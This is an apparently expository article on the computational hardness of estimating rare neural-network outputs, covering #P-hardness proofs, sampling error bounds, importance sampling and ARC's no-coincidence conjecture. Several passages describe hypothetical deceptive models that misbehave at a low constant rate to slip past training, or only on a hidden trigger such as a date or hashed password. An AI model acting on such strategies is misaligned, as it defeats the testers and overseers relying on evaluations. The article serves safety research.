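# Computational hardness of estimating rare neural network outputs, and the no-coincidence conjecture

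## Rare outputs, and what it means for a problem to be hard

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the network does well on average, but a network with an excellent average can still do something terrible on one input in a billion. Low-probability estimation is the problem of estimating how often a network gives a particular output when that output is too rare to show up in testing. AI safety researchers care about this problem because the rare output may be dangerous. Computational complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that classifies problems by how much time and memory they take to solve, studies whether any algorithm can solve it. The known results are mostly discouraging, but they leave some important gaps.

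### The quantity

The formulation used here comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*. The center, ARC for short, is a nonprofit that does mostly theoretical research on AI safety. Its running example is an AI engineering assistant. Write $M$ for the assistant's network, $x$ for a project description and $M(x)$ for the action the network suggests. A distribution $D$ fixes how likely each input is. A test $C$ looks at the suggested action and returns 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm and 0 if not. The quantity to estimate is

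$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\,C(M(x)) = 1\,\big].$$

This is an output probability, meaning the fraction of inputs, weighted by $D$, on which the network gives a stated output. Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, but this changes little because we can count the random bits as part of $x$, as Hilton pointed out in *Low probability estimation* (2025), a talk on ARC's work. Because $C$ can itself be a neural network, $M$ followed by $C$ is one larger network with a yes-or-no output. The problem is then to estimate how often a given network outputs yes.

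An output is rare when its probability is too small for it to show up in any feasible number of trial runs. What counts as rare therefore depends on how many runs are feasible. For a tester who can do a billion runs, a rare output is one with a probability somewhere below one in a billion.

ARC takes the test $C$ for granted, which is a large assumption. By default, it pictures $C$ as a weaker, trusted AI system that gets extra time to examine each suggested action and can question the stronger system about it. Such a checker might miss a cleverly planned catastrophe, or raise so many false alarms that the real ones get lost. ARC sets this problem aside because it thinks the estimation is more likely to fail.

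### Why a tiny probability matters

If a dangerous output has probability $10^{-9}$ per query, a tester who runs the network 100,000 times has about one chance in ten thousand of seeing it. A network that answers a billion independent queries a day produces it about once a day on average. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues start from the same observation, that even rare worst-case behaviour will occur when a model receives billions of queries a day. A malicious system could exploit this difference in scale even if it couldn't tell tests from real use. It would only need to misbehave at a constant rate, low enough to get through training and high enough to succeed eventually, since a system normally spends far longer in use than in training.

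The billion-queries calculation assumes that inputs after release look like inputs during testing, but they usually don't. Users try things the testers never thought of, and some deliberately search for inputs that break the safeguards. Hilton said the main reason to care about tiny probabilities is that they can become large when the input distribution shifts.

In the extreme case, a model misbehaves only on a specific cue. In Hilton's example, the network checks on every input whether the year is 2032 yet, behaves perfectly if not, and does something completely different if so. A tester could change the dates on some newspaper articles and use them as inputs, but a capable model may detect that the articles are inconsistent. She could instead randomise the details she is unsure of, such as the name of the president, so that the resulting distribution includes an input that would pass the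 model's check. She may never draw that input, but she would not need to if she could estimate the probability of the misbehaviour under her distribution.

This helps only if her distribution covers the cue. ARC concedes that if a system is triggered by one specific input that the testers cannot construct, an estimate over the testers' distribution will miss it. Ordinary adversarial training, in which a team searches for bad inputs and trains the model on those it finds, has the same weakness, but worse, because the team has to produce the bad input itself.

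ARC wants to estimate the probability from the weights because the branch that checks for 2032 is in the network whether or not anyone can find an input that triggers it. Its first published tests were far more modest. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied small transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, with one, two or four layers. It estimated how often a chosen token (a word or piece of a word) would be the network's top-ranked output, for tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. In these tests, methods that search for inputs that produce the token did better than methods that model the network's internal activity.

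### Classes of problems

Complexity theorists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves. Deciding whether a given network flags a given input is in P, because running the network once gives the answer.

Suppose we want to know whether the network flags any input at all. With $n$ input bits there are $2^n$ possible inputs, too many to try even for moderate $n$. But if the answer is yes, a single flagged input proves it, and anyone can check that proof quickly. Problems whose yes answers have short, quickly checkable proofs make up the class NP. Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on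 the blog Computational Complexity. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups, one per pair, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all groups of that size.

The opposite question is whether the network has no flagged inputs. A "no" answer to this question has a short proof, again a single flagged input, and problems whose "no" answers have short proofs form the class coNP. Safety engineers would most like to certify a statement of this kind, that a network never does a certain thing. Nobody knows a general way to give short proofs of such statements.

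Counting problems ask how many solutions there are. The class #P contains the counting versions of NP problems, and "how many inputs does this network flag?" is one of them. If all inputs are equally likely, dividing the count by $2^n$ gives the output probability. ARC illustrates this with a logical formula over five true-or-false variables:

$$(x_1 \vee \neg x_3 \vee x_4) \wedge (\neg x_2 \vee x_3 \vee \neg x_5) \wedge (x_2 \vee \neg x_4 \vee x_5).$$

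The formula is true when each of the three bracketed clauses has at least one true entry. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of the variables makes such a formula true, and #3-SAT is the problem of counting the assignments that do. Each clause here fails on exactly 4 of the 32 assignments, and no two clauses can fail together, because any two contain some variable with opposite signs. So $32 - 12 = 20$ assignments satisfy the formula, and a random assignment satisfies it with probability $5/8$. This count is easy to do by hand for five variables, but no known shortcut works in general for five hundred variables and clauses that overlap in complicated ways.

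A reduction is an efficient translation of one problem into another. We can turn the formula above into a question about friends by creating one person for each of the nine entries in the clauses, and making two people friends if they come from different clauses and do not contradict each other (so $x_3$ and $\neg x_3$ are not friends). Three mutual friends then correspond to three entries, one from each clause, that can all be true at once. The formula is satisfiable exactly when such a trio exists. The same construction works for any number of clauses, so a fast method for finding groups of mutual friends would also give a fast method for 3-SAT. According to Fortnow, tens of thousands of problems can be translated into one another in this way.

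"Hard" has this technical meaning: a problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and #P-hard if every counting problem in #P does. Calling a problem hard in this sense compares it with other problems but doesn't give its running time. Problems that look similar can differ surprisingly in hardness. The determinant of a matrix is a sum of products with plus and minus signs, and a standard textbook method computes it quickly. If all the signs are plus, the sum is called the permanent. Leslie Valiant showed in the 1970s that computing the permanent is #P-hard even for matrices of zeros and ones, as Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) recounts.

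Theorists also ask which problems would become easy with an oracle, an imagined device that answers any question of a given kind in one step. Once a tester with an NP oracle learns that a flagged input exists, she can find one by asking one more question per bit. She asks whether some flagged input starts with 0, fixes the first bit according to the answer, and then does the same for each remaining bit, keeping the earlier bits fixed. In practice, engineers use SAT solvers in place of an oracle. These programs search for satisfying assignments and often succeed on large formulas, but they are not guaranteed to.

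### Worst case and average case

All of the hardness notions above concern the worst case, where an algorithm solves a problem only if it is right on every instance. If estimating output probabilities is hard in this sense, any given efficient method will fail on some networks (assuming the separations discussed below), but these may be strange networks that nobody would ever train. An average-case guarantee is weaker, requiring success only on most networks drawn from a stated distribution.

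The average fraction of satisfying assignments over random formulas can be easy to compute, even though deciding whether a particular formula has any satisfying assignment may be infeasible. Suppose a formula has $k$ clauses, each with three different variables and with the negation signs chosen by coin flips. Any fixed assignment makes each clause false with probability $1/8$, independently of the others, so it satisfies all $k$ clauses with probability $(7/8)^k$. Since this is true of every assignment, the average fraction of satisfying assignments over such formulas is exactly $(7/8)^k$.

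In ARC's sharper version, a source produces functions on $N$ inputs. Half of the functions are 0 everywhere, the other half are 1 on a single input, and no efficient algorithm can tell the two kinds apart. The sensible estimate of the probability that a function outputs 1 on a random input is $1/(2N)$. This estimate is right on average but wrong for every individual function, since the true value is either 0 or $1/N$.

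Training, however, selects a network rather than drawing it at random, and ARC says that treating a trained network as random would give a terrible estimate of how often it behaves catastrophically. Typical instances of a problem can also be hard, and cryptography depends on such problems. A good hash function, which scrambles any input into a short string, is quick to compute, yet nobody can feasibly find an input that it sends to a long run of zeros. A network could contain such a function and misbehave only on inputs that produce those zeros.

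### What the hardness results rest on

We can prove that a problem is NP-hard or #P-hard, but concluding that no efficient algorithm solves it requires assuming a separation between complexity classes that nobody has proved. The best-known such assumption is P ≠ NP, which says that some problems with quickly checkable solutions cannot be solved efficiently. If P ≠ NP, exact counting is also infeasible in the worst case, because a count shows whether any solution exists. Nobody knows whether P = NP would make exact counting efficient. The claim that some coNP statements have no short proofs requires NP ≠ coNP, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

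P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow wrote his post. He believes P ≠ NP and does not expect a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". The evidence for his belief is partly sociological. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives two main reasons: many people have looked for a fast algorithm for satisfiability and failed, and such an algorithm would make every other problem in NP easy too. Neither is a proof, as the post acknowledges.

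Beliefs of this kind can turn out to be false, as the Exponential Time Hypothesis did in 2026. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, was that for some fixed $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time at least $2^{cn}$ on formulas with $n$ variables. Fortnow had written in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that nobody was likely to disprove a stronger variant soon. In late October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the original hypothesis, and therefore the stronger variant too. The algorithms in OpenAI's paper and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also count satisfying assignments. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$. A month after the two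 refutations, Cook noted in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) that a simpler one had appeared.

The refutation changes little for rare outputs. The new running time still outgrows every polynomial, so it is compatible with P ≠ NP. OpenAI's algorithm also has no practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version with the best bound uses brute force unless the formula has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The algorithm helps even less with networks, because the usual translation of a network into a 3-SAT formula adds a variable for every internal step, so the saving has to be measured against the size of the whole network rather than the number of its inputs. However, the refutation does invalidate any argument that uses the old hypothesis to conclude that a problem takes exponential time because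 3-SAT reduces to it.

On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI also made progress in the other direction by proving that VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says this problem has been regarded as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. The result shows that no polynomial-size circuit that uses only additions and multiplications computes the permanent. Ordinary programs can do other things, such as inspect individual bits, and Fortnow makes clear in his Computational Complexity post on the proof that a polynomial-time algorithm for #P problems is still logically possible.

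A proof of P ≠ NP would not settle whether NP problems can be solved in practice. Fortnow notes that solvers could still work well on every instance people care about, and that P = NP could be true with an algorithm too slow to use.

### Exact value, approximation, explanation

Whether an output probability is "computable in practice" can mean whether an efficient algorithm can find its exact value, such as the $5/8$ above, or whether one can estimate it. Safety work rarely needs the exact value. ARC argues that a system which sometimes decides to cause a catastrophe will do so vastly more often than a harmless system causes one by accident, so even a crude estimate could tell them apart.

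Whether an efficient algorithm can approximate the probability is therefore a separate question, and the answer depends on whether "close" means within a fixed distance of the true value or within a fixed factor of it. For a rare output, an estimate of zero is always within a tiny distance of the true probability but never within any fixed factor of it. The direction of the error also matters. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that underestimating the probability means missing real failures, while overestimating it causes false alarms and wastes auditing effort.

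The remaining question, which is separate from running time, is whether the probability has a short explanation. ARC gives the example of a two-layer network. The first layer computes $h(x)$, where $h$ is a scrambling function that outputs 1 on half of all inputs, and passes both $h(x)$ and $x$ to the second. The second layer computes $h(x)$ again and outputs 1 if the two values agree. They always agree, so the output probability is 1. A method that models the network one layer at a time and cannot work out the structure of $h$ treats the two values as independent coin flips and estimates $0.5$. The short explanation that both layers compute the same function corrects the estimate to 1.

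"Short" here means short compared with a list of all $2^n$ inputs. *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), allows an explanation to be as large as the network and just as unreadable to a person, because it is meant for use by an estimation algorithm. An explanation can also exist without anyone being able to find it. Suppose a network misbehaves only when the hash of its input equals a stored value. Someone with a matching password can show in one run that the probability of misbehavior is above zero, while someone with only the weights may never find one. ARC's no-coincidence conjecture is that sufficiently surprising regularities in certain circuits always have explanations that an efficient algorithm can check. A proof of the conjecture would show that these explanations exist but would not provide a method for finding them.

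## A network that encodes a logical formula: exact probabilities are #P-hard

A neural network's weights can be chosen by hand so that it computes the truth value of any given logical formula. The network's output probability is then the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula. An efficient algorithm for computing output probabilities exactly could therefore count satisfying assignments efficiently, so the exact problem is #P-hard.

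### Building the network

The three-clause formula from the previous section is enough to show the construction:

$$(x_1 \vee \neg x_3 \vee x_4) \wedge (\neg x_2 \vee x_3 \vee \neg x_5) \wedge (x_2 \vee \neg x_4 \vee x_5).$$

The network consists of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, a standard component of neural networks. A ReLU adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs to get a number $z$, then outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$, which replaces a negative $z$ with zero.

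Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The first clause fails only when all three of its entries are false, which means $x_1 = 0$, $x_3 = 1$ and $x_4 = 0$. The sum $(1-x_1) + x_3 + (1-x_4)$ counts the false entries. It equals 3 when the clause fails and at most 2 otherwise, so subtracting 2 and applying a ReLU gives 1 for a failed clause and 0 for a satisfied one. The other two clauses work the same way:

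$$v_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((1-x_1) + x_3 + (1-x_4) - 2\big)$$
$$v_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(x_2 + (1-x_3) + x_5 - 2\big)$$
$$v_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((1-x_2) + x_4 + (1-x_5) - 2\big)$$

One more unit combines them:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - v_1 - v_2 - v_3).$$

If no clause fails, $y = 1$. If one or more fail, the sum inside the last ReLU is zero or negative, so $y = 0$. For example, the input 00100 gives $v_1 = 1$ and $y = 0$, while for 11100 all three violations are 0 and $y = 1$.

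The network therefore outputs 1 on exactly the 20 of 32 inputs that satisfy the formula, so its probability of outputting 1 is the $5/8$ found earlier.

A formula with $n$ variables and $k$ clauses needs $k + 1$ units. For 500 variables and 2,000 clauses, the network has 2,001 units, which is tiny by current standards, and a short program could write down all the weights almost instantly.

### What an exact answer would give away

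Multiplying the exact output probability by $2^n$ gives the number of satisfying assignments. Since #3-SAT is #P-hard, so is computing the probability. When the inputs are uniformly random bits, the problem is also no harder than #P, because counting the inputs that a network flags is in #P.

The exact probability is hard to compute even though it is short to write down. It is a multiple of $2^{-n}$, so $n$ binary digits after the point are enough. An estimate with an error below $2^{-(n+1)}$ is just as hard to compute, because rounding it gives the right count. For 500 variables, that means an error below about $10^{-151}$, which is more precision than any safety engineer would ask for. Whether much coarser estimates are also hard is a separate question.

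Even deciding whether the probability is zero is NP-hard. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, the output probability is 0, and otherwise it is at least $2^{-n}$. Telling these cases apart therefore solves 3-SAT.

For large $n$, the difference between 0 and $2^{-n}$ matters only if someone already knows a satisfying assignment, as with the password, or if the real inputs differ from the assumed ones.

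Exact probabilities can be hard to compute even when flagged inputs are easy to find. If the network outputs $1 - y$ instead of $y$, it flags every assignment that breaks at least one clause. We can find such an assignment by picking any clause and making its three entries false. The output probability in the example becomes $3/8$. In general, the new probability is one minus the old one, so computing it exactly is still #P-hard.

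Exact counting also seems to be much harder than deciding whether a solution exists. Computational Complexity recounts Toda's proof that the polynomial hierarchy reduces to #P. This hierarchy contains NP and problems that alternate between "there is" and "for all", such as whether there is a setting of the weights that makes a network behave well for all inputs in some region. A device that returned exact output probabilities would make all of these problems easy.

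### Which networks the result covers

The theorem is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that the probability is hard to compute for typical or trained networks. It is easy to compute even for some networks built from formulas. If each clause has three different variables and no two clauses share a variable, the probability is exactly $(7/8)^k$. If the input distribution is concentrated on a short list of inputs, one can compute the probability by running the network on each of them and adding up the probabilities of the inputs it flags.

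Such limits are normal for proofs of this kind. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) admit that they choose the networks in their reductions "without considering how likely they are to arise in natural settings". An average-case theorem would need assumptions about what training produces, and they note that such theorems are very hard to prove except in special cases.

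However, we can't recognise the hard networks by testing them. The Alignment Research Center considers an AI system that acts catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a particular formula. A programmer could turn an ordinary network into such a system by adding the clause units and a few more units that switch the output. If almost no assignments satisfy the formula, the altered network behaves like the original in every feasible test. Ruling out the hard networks would require either an argument about what training produces or an analysis of the weights.

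The counting algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis apply to the formula networks above. Each clause unit reads only three inputs, so in theory those algorithms compute the exact output probability in less than exponential time. According to Computational Complexity, OpenAI's algorithm gives nothing new for NP problems such as Traveling Salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables, and ordinary networks present the same difficulty.

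Most leading SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, which records why a partial assignment failed so that the solver doesn't repeat the mistake. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat this method.

### Continuous inputs

Many networks take real numbers as inputs, for example sensor readings. The output probability is then an integral over the input space. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, write it as

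$$\int \mathbf{1}\{s(x) \ge 0\}\, p(x)\, dx,$$

where $p$ is the density of the inputs and $s(x)$ measures how badly the network violates some requirement on input $x$. The requirement fails when $s(x)$ is zero or more.

If the inputs are uniform on a cube, this integral is a volume. One ReLU can check one linear inequality, so a network with several ReLUs can identify exactly the inputs that satisfy several inequalities at once. Those inputs form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Martin Dyer and Alan Frieze proved that computing the volume of a polytope is #P-hard.

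An explicit formula for the volume suggests where the difficulty comes from. For positive weights $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the part of the unit cube where $a_1x_1 + \dots + a_nx_n \le b$ has volume

$$\frac{1}{n!\,a_1 \cdots a_n} \sum_{v} (-1)^{|v|}\,(b - a \cdot v)^n,$$

where $v$ runs over the corners of the cube that satisfy the inequality and $|v|$ is the number of ones in $v$. For $x_1 + x_2 \le 1.5$ in a square, three corners qualify, and the volume is $(2.25 - 0.25 - 0.25)/2 = 7/8$. In $n$ dimensions there can be close to $2^n$ qualifying corners. If the weights are small whole numbers, we can group corners with the same value of $a \cdot v$ and finish quickly, so a large number of corners does not by itself make the volume hard to compute.

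The formula network also works with continuous inputs. A pair of ReLUs can round each input to 0 or 1, except in a narrow band around $1/2$. If the bands are narrow enough, the chance that any input lands in one is below $2^{-(n+1)}$, so multiplying the exact volume by $2^n$ and rounding to the nearest integer again gives the number of satisfying assignments.

Real computers store numbers with finitely many bits, so the continuous case is an idealisation. Marro and Lombardi state their theorems for input spaces of fixed size and precision, which include most image formats and 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. The output probability over such a space is a finite sum. With truly continuous inputs, however, an output probability of zero doesn't rule out failure, because a network can still fail on a single flagged point, which has zero volume.

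### Language models

A language model computes a score $z_t$ for every token $t$ and usually turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $e^{z_t}/\sum_s e^{z_s}$. Since an exponential is never zero, every token has a nonzero probability after every prompt, so it is trivially true that a dangerous token can appear.

The argument about exact values still works. Suppose a model gives the dangerous token probability $0.9$ when the prompt encodes a satisfying assignment and $0.1$ when it doesn't. For the three-clause formula, the average over all 32 prompts is

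$$\tfrac{5}{8} \cdot 0.9 + \tfrac{3}{8} \cdot 0.1 = 0.6.$$

Anyone who knows the average can work backwards, since $(0.6 - 0.1)/(0.9 - 0.1) = 5/8$. Computing the exact average is therefore still #P-hard.

The argument about zero fails in this model, however, because an unsatisfiable formula gives an average of $0.1$. One way to repair the argument is to count only the prompts for which the dangerous token has the highest score, because the probability can then be exactly zero. Wu and Hilton used this definition in their experiments.

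The other way is to keep the softmax and make the scores more extreme. Suppose the model has only two tokens, and the dangerous token's score is $n$ above the other's on satisfying prompts and $n$ below it on all others. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the average probability of the dangerous token is less than $e^{-n}$. A single satisfying assignment raises it to at least $2^{-(n+1)}$. For $n = 100$, the two values are about $4 \times 10^{-44}$ and $4 \times 10^{-31}$. Distinguishing the two cases is NP-hard, even though neither probability is zero.

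### What verifiers can and cannot check

Researchers in neural network verification usually ask whether any input in a given region makes the network violate a given requirement. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange have also proved it.

Marro and Lombardi proved similar results for adversarial attacks, in which a small change to an input changes the network's classification. Deciding whether such a change exists within a given distance is NP-complete, and deciding whether none exists is coNP-complete. They also showed that finding weights that make a network robust around even one input is complete for the next level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the levels are distinct, as most theorists believe, finding such weights is infeasible even with an NP oracle.

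Luca Marzari and colleagues study the problem of counting the inputs on which a network violates a safety requirement. This problem is #P-hard because a network can encode a logical formula.

In 2018, Webb and colleagues reported that exact methods could handle networks with more than one hidden layer only if the networks were piecewise linear, such as ReLU networks. Even those methods, they reported, did not scale to common image classifiers with hundreds of inputs. A standard test case was a set of small networks that choose among five steering decisions to keep an unmanned aircraft from colliding with another aircraft.

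Splitting the inputs into regions can bound a probability. In the three-clause example, fixing $x_1 = 0$, $x_3 = 1$ and $x_4 = 0$ forces the output to 0 on four inputs, so the probability of outputting 1 is at most $28/32$. Fixing $x_1 = x_2 = x_3 = 1$ forces the output to 1 on four other inputs, so the probability is at least $4/32$. Further splits close the gap, but the number of splits needed grows exponentially in the worst case.

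Heuristics can work well on particular networks even when a problem is hard in the worst case. Marro and Lombardi ran seven heuristic attacks on small image classifiers and compared the nearest misclassified input the attacks found with the true nearest one. On average, the combined attacks overestimated the distance by only 2 to 5 percent. But this comparison is possible only for networks small enough for an exact tool to handle, and it concerns the distance to the nearest failure rather than the probability of failure.

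### The permanent as an output probability

The proof of VP ≠ VNP concerns the permanent, which is also the output probability of a simple network, up to an easy factor. Arrange $n^2$ input bits in a square grid, and let the network output 1 when every row and every column contains exactly one 1. Two ReLUs per row and two per column can check this. Suppose the bit in row $i$ and column $j$ is 1 with probability $w_{ij} < 1$, independently of the others. Adding up the probabilities of all valid grids gives

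$$\Pr[\text{output } 1] = \prod_{i,j}(1 - w_{ij}) \cdot \mathrm{perm}\!\left(\frac{w_{ij}}{1 - w_{ij}}\right).$$

A matrix of zeros and ones defines an input distribution in which each bit is fixed at 0 where the matrix has a zero and is a fair coin flip where it has a one. The network then outputs 1 with probability equal to the matrix's permanent divided by $2^m$, where $m$ is the number of ones. For example, the three-by-three matrix of ones has permanent 6, so the probability is $6/512$. By Valiant's theorem, computing this probability exactly is #P-hard in general. All of the difficulty comes from the input distribution, since the flagged inputs can be described in a sentence.

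VP is the class of polynomial families, with polynomially many variables and polynomial degree, that small circuits of additions and multiplications can compute. VNP contains sums of the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{e \in \{0,1\}^m} g(x, e),$$

where $g$ is in VP. Output probabilities have the same shape, since they add up a term for each of exponentially many inputs. The permanent is one of the hardest polynomials in VNP, so the two classes are equal only if small circuits can compute it.

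Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent of an $n \times n$ matrix needs circuits of size at least $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$. Aaronson gives the exponent on $\log n$ in OpenAI's proof as $5/4$ instead of $4/3$. So no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the grid network's output probability from the values $w_{ij}$. (Converting between $w$ and $w/(1-w)$ takes divisions, but a standard technique removes them.) Unlike the #P-hardness results, this lower bound holds without any unproved assumption.

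The bound is far from exponential, however. Ignoring the unknown constant, it is $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ for a 256-by-256 matrix, the same as the number of entries. The best known circuits have size around $2^n$, or $2^{256}$ here.

Computational Complexity illustrates how different algebraic circuits can be from logical ones. Deciding whether a formula like the three-clause one is ever true is NP-complete, but a randomized algorithm can easily decide whether an algebraic circuit in VP computes a nonzero polynomial. A nonzero polynomial of modest degree is nonzero at most points of a large enough grid, so random trials soon find a nonzero value, while a formula can be true on only one of its $2^n$ assignments. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, then raised it to 96 after VP ≠ VNP was proved.

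## Running the network on random inputs: additive and multiplicative error

Exact output probabilities are infeasible to compute in general, but anyone who can run a network can estimate them by drawing $N$ inputs independently from the distribution $D$, running the network on each, and taking the fraction of runs that gave the output in question. On average this fraction equals the true probability $p$. Whether it is close enough to $p$ to be useful depends on $N$ and on how closeness is measured.

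### Additive error

An estimate has additive error $\varepsilon$ if it lies within $\varepsilon$ of $p$. Write $\hat p$ for the observed fraction. Hoeffding's bound, a standard result about averages of independent quantities between 0 and 1, gives

$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon\,\big] \le 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}.$$

If we accept a probability $\delta$ of a bad estimate, we can set the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solve for $N$:

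$$N = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For an error of at most $0.01$ with 95% confidence, $\delta$ is $0.05$ and $N$ is about 18,400.

$N$ does not depend on the size of the network or the number of possible inputs. A network with a trillion weights needs the same 18,400 runs as the four-unit network for the three-clause formula, although each run takes far more computation. Increasing the confidence by lowering $\delta$ to one in a million only raises $N$ to about 72,500, but halving the error $\varepsilon$ quadruples $N$. Recovering an exact count over $n$ input bits would need an error below $2^{-(n+1)}$ and therefore more than $2^{2n}$ runs, while trying every input would take only $2^n$.

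The guarantee is empty for rare outputs. If $p$ is at most $\varepsilon$, then zero is within $\varepsilon$ of $p$, so a program that prints 0 without running the network meets the guarantee. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that program passes even for a system that fails on 1% of its inputs, which is ten million failures a day at a billion queries a day.

### Counting hits

An estimate has multiplicative error $c$ if it lies between $p/c$ and $cp$. Sampling can achieve this, but only after enough hits, meaning runs that give the output. The standard deviation of $\hat p$, as a fraction of $p$, is

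$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}.$$

A relative standard error of 10% therefore takes about 100 expected hits. At $p = 10^{-9}$ that means $10^{11}$ runs, or about three years at a thousand runs per second. A tester who doesn't know $p$ in advance can keep going until the hundredth hit, which gives roughly the same relative error for any nonzero $p$, but she will never stop if $p$ is zero.

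In practice she usually stops with no hits. The chance of no hits in $N$ runs is $(1-p)^N \approx e^{-Np}$, which drops to 5% when $Np$ is about 3. So after $N$ runs with no hits, she can conclude with 95% confidence that $p$ is below about $3/N$. For 18,400 clean runs the limit is $1.6 \times 10^{-4}$. Three billion clean runs lower it to $10^{-9}$, which still allows a failure a day at a billion queries a day. As Wu and Hilton point out, a sample mean of zero can't distinguish $10^{-10}$ from $10^{-20}$.

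In their experiments, they gave each estimation method $2^{16}$ runs (about 65,000) and estimated the ground-truth probabilities by running the network $2^{32}$ times (about 4.3 billion). Even in that larger sample, a token with probability $10^{-9}$ would be expected to appear only about four times. The relative standard error of its ground-truth probability is therefore nearly 50%, compared with about half a percent for a token with probability $10^{-5}$.

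If the flagged inputs are placed at random, choosing inputs cleverly doesn't help a tester who looks only at the outputs. Suppose a fraction $p$ of all inputs are flagged. Every run before the first hit returns "no", so she learns nothing about which input to try next, and $N$ runs find a flagged input with probability at most $Np$. To do better, she needs information from inside the network or some other reason to expect that some inputs are more likely to be flagged than others.

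### Sampling where the hits are

Importance sampling uses such information to choose a different distribution $Q$, under which hits are common. The tester draws inputs from $Q$ and weights each hit by $D(x)/Q(x)$ to correct for the change. The average weight, counting misses as zero, is an unbiased estimate of $p$, provided $Q$ can produce every flagged input.

Suppose a network flags an input only when 30 fair random bits all equal 1, so that $p = 2^{-30}$, or about $9.3 \times 10^{-10}$. If we instead make each bit 1 with probability $0.9$, the network flags about 4.2% of inputs, and we weight each flagged input by $(0.5/0.9)^{30} \approx 2.2 \times 10^{-8}$ to correct for the change. The flag rate times this weight is again $2^{-30}$, but a 10% relative standard error takes about 2,300 runs instead of $10^{11}$.

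The saving depends on knowing to push the bits towards 1. Wu and Hilton searched for a good $Q$ with gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the target token's score. They concede that finding a good $Q$ is at least as hard as the search in adversarial training, because if the flagged inputs are hard to find, the method will probably return zero.

Splitting breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely steps. Webb and colleagues used it on image classifiers, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* adapts it to the internal activity of language models. A score measures how close each input comes to triggering the output, and the thresholds $L_1 < L_2 < \dots$ rise towards the score at which the output occurs. The probability of the output is then the chance of passing $L_1$, times the chance of passing $L_2$ given that the input passed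 $L_1$, and so on. Nine steps with a one-in-ten chance each give $10^{-9}$. If the tester could draw fresh independent inputs at every level, 8,100 per level, or about 73,000 in all, would give a 10% relative standard error.

In practice she makes the new inputs by randomly altering those that passed the last level, so they are not fully independent. The method also needs a score that rises gradually. If a network misbehaves only on the right password, every wrong password may score the same, in which case the score can't guide the search.

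### Why no fixed factor is safe

Unless P = NP, no efficient method can estimate every network's output probability $p$ within a fixed factor $c$, however large. Such an estimate is zero exactly when $p$ is zero, so it would settle whether $p$ is zero, which is already NP-hard to decide for formula networks. An efficient randomised method that was usually right would make it possible to solve every NP problem in randomised polynomial time, which theorists also think unlikely.

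The relative accuracy of sampling depends heavily on which output we count. If every clause has three different variables, the network with output $1 - y$ returns 1 on at least one input in eight, because a single clause fails that often. Plain sampling estimates that fraction to within 10% relative standard error in at most 700 runs. The same runs estimate the probability that $y = 1$ with a small additive error, but they do not guarantee a small relative error. Similarly, a safety engineer who knows a system's success rate to within a factor of 1.0001 may not know even the order of magnitude of its failure rate.

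NP-hardness concerns probabilities that shrink exponentially as the network grows. For a fixed threshold such as $10^{-9}$, a few billion runs are enough to detect any output above it, and any fixed number of runs counts as efficient in complexity theory. But a formula with 30 variables has an output probability of either zero or at least $2^{-30} \approx 10^{-9}$, so a general method that detected probabilities this small much faster than sampling would also search 30-bit inputs much faster than brute force. SAT solvers do this for many formulas, but nobody knows how to do it for a network that computes a good hash function.

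### The copying trick

One might hope that a very rough estimate, say within a factor of a thousand, would be easier to get than one within 1%. For a method that works on all networks, it isn't. Take $k$ copies of a network, give each copy its own independent input, and add a unit that outputs 1 only if every copy does:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(y_1 + y_2 + \dots + y_k - (k-1)\big).$$

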